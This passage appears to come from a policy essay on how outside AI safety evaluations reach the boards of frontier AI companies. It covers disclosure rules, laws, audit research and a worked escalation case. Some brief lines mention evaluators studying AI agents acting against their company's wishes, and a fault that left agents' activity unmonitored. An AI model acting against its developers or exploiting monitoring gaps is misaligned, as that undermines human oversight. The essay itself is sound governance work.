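The review also appeared 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. METR may have told Anthropic its view much earlier, and the review depended on a risk report that Anthropic did not publish until August. But if directors had waited for the public version, they would have learned about a possible early warning almost four months late. So a right to publish cannot replace a rule about when directors hear of a serious finding.

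Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consulting company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report their findings, and that nobody has settled how to fund these evaluators. Money is one reason to want such standards. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, but a consulting firm with a large shared programme has far more to lose from a quarrel than Carl Stokes did when he lowered a fire-safety rating at the TMO's request.

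### Who would hear about a finding at Anthropic

At Anthropic, a serious finding could go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board of directors, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, so a finding that goes no further than this officer reaches management but not the board. The board oversees this officer and the chief executive. The trust has special shares that let it elect directors, eventually a majority. Its trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, do not run the company, and cannot stop a release themselves.

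Under version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company's safeguards were adequate for a model. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share their decision, the report behind it and any external feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

That rule would have covered the hypothetical finding, because the advice to wait for a longer test was external feedback on a decision to proceed. It would have been weaker when no such decision was pending, as with a warning about a model already in use. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy with one built around regular risk reports, so the old promise may no longer apply. But the promise shows that Anthropic thought it practical to send outsiders' comments to directors before a release.

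The Trust could serve as a second route if the board ignored a warning. Trustees who learned that directors had not read an evaluator's report could appoint other directors, but someone would have to tell them. In its founding description of the Trust, Anthropic promised it notice only of actions that could significantly change the company or its business, which would not obviously include an evaluator's finding.

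### Google and Meta

Much less is public about Google and Meta. Both took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and studied the risk of AI agents inside a company acting against its wishes.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, participants could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over that version. METR stated that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. In this respect, the pilot worked better for outside readers than METR's later assessment at Anthropic, where they could not see most of the best evidence.

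The private reports would be more useful to directors than the public one because each concerns a single company. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, also describes the reports as company-specific. But a report given to "the company" could go to a security engineer, the head of AI or the chair of the board. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) names internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that review responses to dangerous capabilities. None of them is a committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent. Meta has no known public commitment to give its directors an evaluator's full findings.

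| Company | Who gets the full findings | What the company can remove before publication | Promise to directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For Transluce's pilot, the Safety and Security Committee | Non-public information; Transluce also cannot publish on internal-only models | Yes, for Transluce; unclear for the other three |
| Anthropic | Not stated beyond the company | Non-public information, but not METR's conclusions | External feedback under a 2024 policy, since replaced |
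| Google | The company, in a private report from METR | Non-public evidence | None known |
| Meta | The company, in a private report from METR | Non-public evidence | None known |

Directors may receive outside evaluators' findings even if their company has not publicly promised to share them. Alphabet's board, for example, may have read METR's private report in full. But shareholders, evaluators and the public cannot rely on a practice that nobody has described, and a new chief executive could end it without breaking any commitment.

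### What the law sends to directors

New AI laws require several safety reports, most of which go to the public or a government office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most powerful models and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined.

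| Document | Who must receive it |
|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public |
| SB 53: summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| SB 53: reports of critical safety incidents | The same office, within 15 days |
| SB 53: employees' internal safety disclosures and the company's responses | Officers and directors, at least once a quarter |
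| EU code: report on a model's systemic risks, with available reports by outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code: assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate | The board in its supervisory role, or another independent body |

The fourth row describes the only part of SB 53 that requires a company to send safety concerns to its directors. Large developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously and must share these disclosures with directors, so a single line in a risk table would arguably not be enough. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the disclosure with that person. Directors could therefore hear about a chief executive's alleged misconduct without the company telling the chief executive first.

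Outside evaluators cannot use this process, because it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator's finding could go through it only if one of these employees reported it and it concerned a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An employee might conclude that the danger in the invented case does not fit the definition, because a human would carry out the attack.

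A warning may also reach directors too late. In the invented case, the testers finish about 32 days before the planned release. If an employee reports the testers' warning that same day and the company shares disclosures with directors once every 91 days, the chance that the next batch reaches them before the release is 32 ÷ 91, or about 35%. The company could share the warning sooner, but the law does not require it to.

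SB 53 does help directors indirectly. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A director who reads the public version will learn that an outside evaluation took place and that a longer text exists. Pike River's directors, however, knew that their insurers' survey existed and did not ask to read it.

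The EU code comes closer to a general duty to inform directors. Under the code, signatories should assign oversight of systemic risks, meaning severe dangers from the most capable models, to a board committee or another independent body. That body should also receive assurance, from inside the company and where appropriate from outside, that the company's processes are adequate. But a board can be accurately told that the testing process is sound without learning that one test went badly. Wells Fargo's auditors gave this kind of assurance when they rated the bank's system for detecting misconduct "Effective."

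The AI Office may get more detail than the directors. A signatory's report on a model should include any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. This gives the Office a copy that managers cannot quietly change, so they are more likely to be caught if they give directors a milder account. The company still decides what confidential material evaluators may include in those reports.

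Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028 under SB 315, signed in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Financial auditors report to a committee of directors as well as to management, and safety auditors could do the same. Publishing an audit summary or filing it with a state official would not ensure that directors see the full audit. Annual audits will also miss many releases, since leading AI companies now release new models every few months. They may be better at finding recurring problems, such as late reports to directors, than at stopping a single dangerous product.

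### The dismissed researchers

Contracts and laws specify who officially receives a finding, but employees often explain it to those recipients. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had worked with outside experts. The following week, the three sent a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies at OpenAI, and published it.

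*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes jobs that placed two of them between outsiders and senior people at the company. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. According to the letter, he did this "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" and kept his managers informed. He also said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

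OpenAI, however, wrote on social media that a "thorough investigation" had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers disputed that the policies were clear. They said OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. They also denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site.

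Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and wrote that she had asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it. IT staff did not remove it, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident. She said she reported this to the executive within minutes. The letter also mentions rumours about "a shared board-level memo". The three say nobody at OpenAI had put this allegation to them.

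Neither the researchers nor OpenAI has published enough evidence to settle who was right, and both have an interest in defending what they did. A company would be foolish to let outside evaluators see its most sensitive systems without setting and enforcing rules on what staff may tell them.

The dismissals could affect what directors hear, even if OpenAI was entirely justified. In the invented case, the evaluators' contact at the company was the first person to read their draft, and Korbak held a similar position. A contact who is unsure what the rules allow has good reason to pass on only what the contract requires and leave awkward explanations to someone more senior. The researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns and work openly with outside groups. This was their impression in the week after they lost their jobs, and no survey of OpenAI's staff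 has tested it.

OpenAI was asked to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff. For example, the rules could always allow an evaluator's contact to tell the safety committee that a report exists, without revealing its contents. The committee could then ask for the report.

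## Which checks reduce filtering

A safety committee can ask for a report only if it knows that the report exists. The easiest check is to tell directors which reports to expect before anyone knows what the evaluators will find. Other checks include sending directors the original text, letting them question the people who wrote it, and giving staff a way to bypass their managers. Nobody has measured how well any of these checks works on outside safety findings at AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from financial auditing and staff hotlines.

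### A register of evaluations

A register lists every outside evaluation that the company commissions, with its subject, the date the report is due and any decision it could affect. The company adds each entry when it signs the contract, before there are any findings that someone might want to hide. This makes withholding and delay harder, because directors can see when a report is overdue. In the disclosure model, executives withhold only the worst reports once directors are almost sure that a report exists. A list of completed reviews might have been enough at Pike River, but it would not reveal a report that managers keep calling a draft.

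Britain's health service tried a similar check. An inquiry into maternity care at the Morecambe Bay hospitals, chaired by Bill Kirkup, recommended that hospitals register all external reviews of suspected failings with their regulator, the Care Quality Commission. The government and the regulator accepted the recommendation. But Patient Safety Learning's *Royal colleges should be more open on care reviews* reports that hospitals had commissioned dozens of reviews from doctors' professional bodies over three years, and that few became public. In some cases the regulator did not know about the review or had not seen the final report.

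Someone therefore needs to check a register against other records. Payment records are a poor choice at AI companies because some evaluators take no fee. Lists of confidentiality agreements and of outsiders with accounts on the company's systems would miss fewer evaluators.

Managers can get around a complete register by setting a due date that falls after the release, so the register should show the planned release date beside the due date. They can also ask for advice orally, or not ask at all. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a company that chooses when to be assessed may commission assessments mainly when it expects good results. Directors can prevent this by deciding for themselves which releases need an outside evaluation.

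### The full report, with management's reply

The evaluator can send the finished report to a board committee and to management at the same time, to stop managers from weakening a finding as they summarise it. Management then adds its own summary and a reply to each recommendation. Charnock and colleagues want AI developers to publish such replies, with a timetable for the recommendations they accept and reasons for rejecting the rest. Bank supervisors already write to boards directly about serious problems.

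The reply also gives managers, such as Peter Maddison at the TMO, a way to disagree with an assessor without changing the assessor's rating.

One objection to these checks is that directors already have too much to read. In KPMG's *ACI 2015 Global Survey Report* (2016), which covered audit committees in 35 countries, half of the respondents said the job was getting harder given their time and expertise. Adding reviewers can make this worse. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) warns of "assurance fatigue" when a board hears from many reviewers who don't coordinate their work.

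But the full text does not have to go to everyone. The evaluator can write a two-page summary, which takes about four minutes to read at Pantelides's rate of 30 pages an hour. One committee member can spend two hours on the other 60 pages. A company with 36 consultants, like Pike River, would have to limit this to reports on its most serious risks.

Giving directors the full report doesn't help if the evaluator left out the problem, as with McKinsey's review for Wells Fargo. Managers can also press for changes before the report is final, as the TMO did. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften findings if they depend on the company for future work or become close to its staff. They suggest that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between reviews and wait a while before taking a job at a company they have assessed. Rotation is difficult because each new team has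 to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified to do the work. An easier precaution is for evaluators to list every conclusion that changed after the company saw the draft.

### What directors do with auditors' findings

When financial auditors find errors in a public company's annual accounts and make management correct them, they must tell the board's audit committee. Management can't withhold these corrections, called audit adjustments, from the committee. They are useful for research because the public normally never sees them, so directors who act on one are probably not just protecting their reputations after a scandal.

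China's audit regulator collects audit adjustments, and researchers obtained them for nearly 3,000 companies over the ten years to 2019. In *Auditor-provided nonpublic signals of misreporting and CFO dismissal*, Lamoreaux, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that companies were more likely to dismiss their chief financial officer after an adjustment. This result came mainly from adjustments that reduced income, where management's original figures had overstated it.

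The researchers described an earlier version of the paper in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Boards Use Auditor-Provided, Non-Public Information in Overseeing Management*. They reported that large adjustments also made chief executives more likely to be dismissed, but the published abstract mentions only finance chiefs. In the earlier version, adjustments affected dismissals when auditors informed a larger share of the board directly, when directors owned more shares and when the chief executive did not chair the board. Directors seemed less concerned if the company was performing well.

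This suggests that boards use outside information when they get it, which is a reason to send an evaluator's summary to every director, not only to a committee. It also suggests that a warning may have the least effect at a company whose products are selling well.

The study can't show that the adjustments caused the dismissals, because a finance chief who produces bad accounts may also be doing other things badly. An adjustment is also easier to act on than most safety findings, because it is a sum of money and the auditor has already made management correct it. The study measured dismissals, not how much managers hid, and a finance chief who has seen a predecessor dismissed after an adjustment has more reason to hide problems from the auditors.

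Managers can still influence which auditor a company uses. A research summary from the American Accounting Association describes interviews with 21 partners at the four largest American accounting firms, averaging almost 27 years' experience. The partners thought audit committees had become more diligent and independent. But they thought the chief executive or finance chief often had the most influence in practice over hiring and dismissing the auditor, although American law gives that job to the committee. An AI company's safety committee would have the same problem if it formally appointed evaluators but always accepted management's choice.

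### Private sessions

Directors can also meet an evaluator without any executives in the room. This makes it harder for managers to weaken a finding by retelling it and lets the evaluator correct a misleading summary. According to AB Magazine's *What keeps audit committees awake*, committee chairs highly value informal warnings from auditors without the finance chief present. One chair called auditors the "only opportunity to look into the company independently of management". These are opinions from people who like the practice, and they don't show how often private sessions reveal something directors would otherwise have missed.

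The session should follow every evaluation automatically. If it happens only when somebody asks, management learns from the request that there is a problem, and an evaluator hoping for another contract may not ask.

Directors without technical knowledge may worry that they won't know what to ask. Alice Perkins said as much about IT at the Post Office. But they can learn a lot from questions that need no expertise:

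- What did you advise the company to do?
- Did any of your conclusions change after the company saw the draft?
- What did you ask to see and not get?

The first question would have been enough in the invented case. Judging whether 50 attempts are enough to test a safeguard is harder, and the committee may need to pay its own technical adviser to do it.

Executives may become more guarded if outsiders regularly talk to the board alone. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who expects tougher monitoring tells directors less. Charnock and colleagues expect a similar effect among staff, who may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. Companies may also be reluctant to share records that a court could later obtain. Nobody has measured how much information boards would lose this way. The loss would matter most for problems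 that only insiders know about, which is one reason not to rely on outside evaluators alone.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors can see whether managers are filtering findings, which directors can't easily do themselves, and can tell a board committee directly. As Schuett explains, the executive in charge of risk tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

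Internal auditors at an AI company could ask why the developers ran some safety tests and not others, challenge optimistic readings of the results, or sit in on meetings to see whether the company follows its own safety policy. When Schuett argued for this, none of the leading developers appeared to have an internal audit team, based on public information. He cites Sam Altman's dismissal as a warning of what can happen when a board and its executives know different things, but doubts that anyone can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome.

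Schuett concedes that audits cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other improvements before releasing GPT-4. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, and that fixing them could have taken weeks or months more. Few people know both auditing and AI, and senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors.

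*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), compares audits of the models, of the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring, and of the company's governance, including how it escalates problems. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it costs the most and interferes most with releases, and its results go out of date fastest. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their results stay valid longest.

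Governance audits are also the kind of audit that could detect filtering. Auditors could pick ten outside findings at random, compare each original report with what directors received, and tell the committee about any differences. If managers had diluted 20% of all findings, a sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one diluted finding. If they had diluted 5%, the chance would be only 40%, so the auditors should also check every finding that advised against a release.

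An annual audit would be too slow for some purposes, since Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at roughly 110 days. They favour a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This arrangement lets the company limit who sees its most sensitive material, but its own employees may be less independent than an outside firm.

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors rated the risk of fraud lower when reporting to the audit committee than when reporting to management. Reporting to the board is supposed to protect auditors from the managers they investigate, but these auditors felt that reporting a high risk to the committee was a greater personal threat. Perhaps they expected executives to resent hearing bad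 news from directors, although the threat can also come from the committee itself.

The experiment concerned fraud, not safety, and it tested company employees. An outside evaluator has less to fear from a manager but may want another contract. Directors should still not assume that a report addressed to them is franker than one addressed to management. Asking for the evidence as well as the rating should help, because an evaluator can more easily lower a rating from "high" to "medium" than change the number of successful attacks.

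Rittenberg reports that auditors who resist pressure to change their findings sometimes suffer pay cuts, unwanted transfers or dismissal. *Internal audit quality and resistance to pressure* uses data from the same global survey and finds that heads of audit with more experience, training and professional certification were better at resisting. This may be partly because they could find another job more easily. A board committee can partly protect less secure auditors by controlling the head of audit's pay and dismissal.

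Managers can still keep auditors away from an awkward subject. About half of the heads of audit in the North American survey said this had happened to them. Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) reports that the researchers advise auditors, among other things, to build a strong relationship with the audit committee. The committee could help by approving the audit plan and requiring a written reason whenever someone removes a subject from it.

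### Staff reporting lines

An employee who knows that managers are holding back a finding can tell the board through a hotline. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied how companies used hotlines run by NAVEX Global, which supplies over half of the 500 largest American companies. They considered a hotline more actively used if more employees made reports, the reports gave more detail, and management followed up more.

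Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports as the main result that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of internal whistleblowing systems was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits and 9.1% less paid in settlements the following year. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%, according to SHRM's *Whistleblowers*.

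Hotlines may not be the only reason that companies that use them more have fewer lawsuits. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that companies use hotlines less actively if they are growing fast or have weak governance or weak internal controls, so well-run companies might have had fewer lawsuits anyway. The finding also suggests that hotlines are used least where directors most need them. That may apply to the leading AI companies, which have been growing very fast.

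*The Whistleblowing Paradox* (Boise State University, 2026) stresses that formal protections do not make it safe to report a superior. Most organisations fail to create the conditions in which hotlines work. Managers can defeat a hotline by reading the reports first. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive the reports instead. Auditors are independent of management but inside the company, so an employee could tell them about a dangerous ability in a model without making it public. Charnock and colleagues want whistleblower protections for evaluators too, with exceptions to their confidentiality agreements for serious safety risks.

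### Who decides what to escalate

All these routes can bring directors more findings than they have time for, so someone has to decide which ones need their attention. Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for embedded assessments.

| Who hears about a serious concern | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Companies accept it most easily | The evaluator has no recourse if the company does nothing |
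| A senior employee responsible for safety | One named person has to respond, and the finding leaves the team under review | That person may play it down or lack the power to act |
| The board or another oversight body | Its members can order changes | It needs a clear threshold and real independence from management |
| A government body | It can act when the company's own oversight has failed | Companies may refuse to take part |

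One proposal is for a senior safety employee to see all findings now, and for serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, concerns would go to government as a last resort.

METR's first assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, seems to have had no formal escalation procedure. Anthropic still took less than 24 hours to fix one fault that had left some of its AI agents' activity unmonitored. A company that wants to fix a problem hardly needs an escalation procedure, but the procedure matters when managers disagree with the evaluator or think the fix would cost too much.

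Charnock and colleagues do not specify what should count as serious or unresolved. If the senior employee decides, management still chooses what directors hear. If evaluators decide, they may send too much for fear of failing to warn the board. Fixed rules would leave less to either side's judgement. For example, advice against a release could always go to the board at once, and any other important recommendation could go there if management had not dealt with it within 30 days. An evaluator who has left the company may not know whether management has acted, so the second rule needs either a follow-up visit or an evaluator who stays.

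### One finding under two sets of rules

In the invented case, testing ends 32 days before the planned release. Suppose the board meets a week before the release. The middle column below shows what happens if only management passes on the finding. The right-hand column shows what happens if the company keeps a register, the evaluator writes to directors, management has to reply, and the committee holds a private session.

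| Days before release | Management passes on the finding | Directors also have their own route |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Testing begins | Testing begins, and the register lists a report due in 15 days |
| 32 | The draft goes to the evaluator's contact | The contact gets the draft and has five days to correct errors and request redactions |
| 27 | Engineers add that the fix has cut successful attacks by a third | The committee and management get the final report, without the attack transcripts but with the advice to wait |
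| 22 | An executive leaves out the advice to wait | Management replies that a further filter will solve the problem |
| 20 | Lawyers soften the wording | In the private session, the testers say that nobody has tested the filter |
| 7 | Directors see one row: "Residual risk: medium" | Directors see the evaluator's summary, management's reply and the results of a new test of the filter |

The new test is possible because the committee learns about the gap 20 days before the release. The original testing took ten days, so a second round of the same length would leave three days to write up the results before the meeting. If a director first asked about the gap at the meeting, a week before the release, the company would have to postpone the release to run the same test.

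On a board of ten, one director would spend two hours reading the main report and the other nine would spend about four minutes each on the summary, a total of a little over two and a half hours.

Managers could still interfere during the five days they have the draft. Suppose the testers want another contract and agree to change "should not release" to "may wish to consider further testing". The committee might trust the weaker sentence more because it came directly from the evaluator. But the report would still give 4 successes in 50 attempts, and the testers would have to either list the change or hide it from the directors when asked about it in the private session.

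The directors might still approve the release, either because the filter works well in the second test or because they decide that a rival's launch means the company would lose too much by waiting. The minutes would show that they had read the evaluator's advice and explain why they did not follow it.
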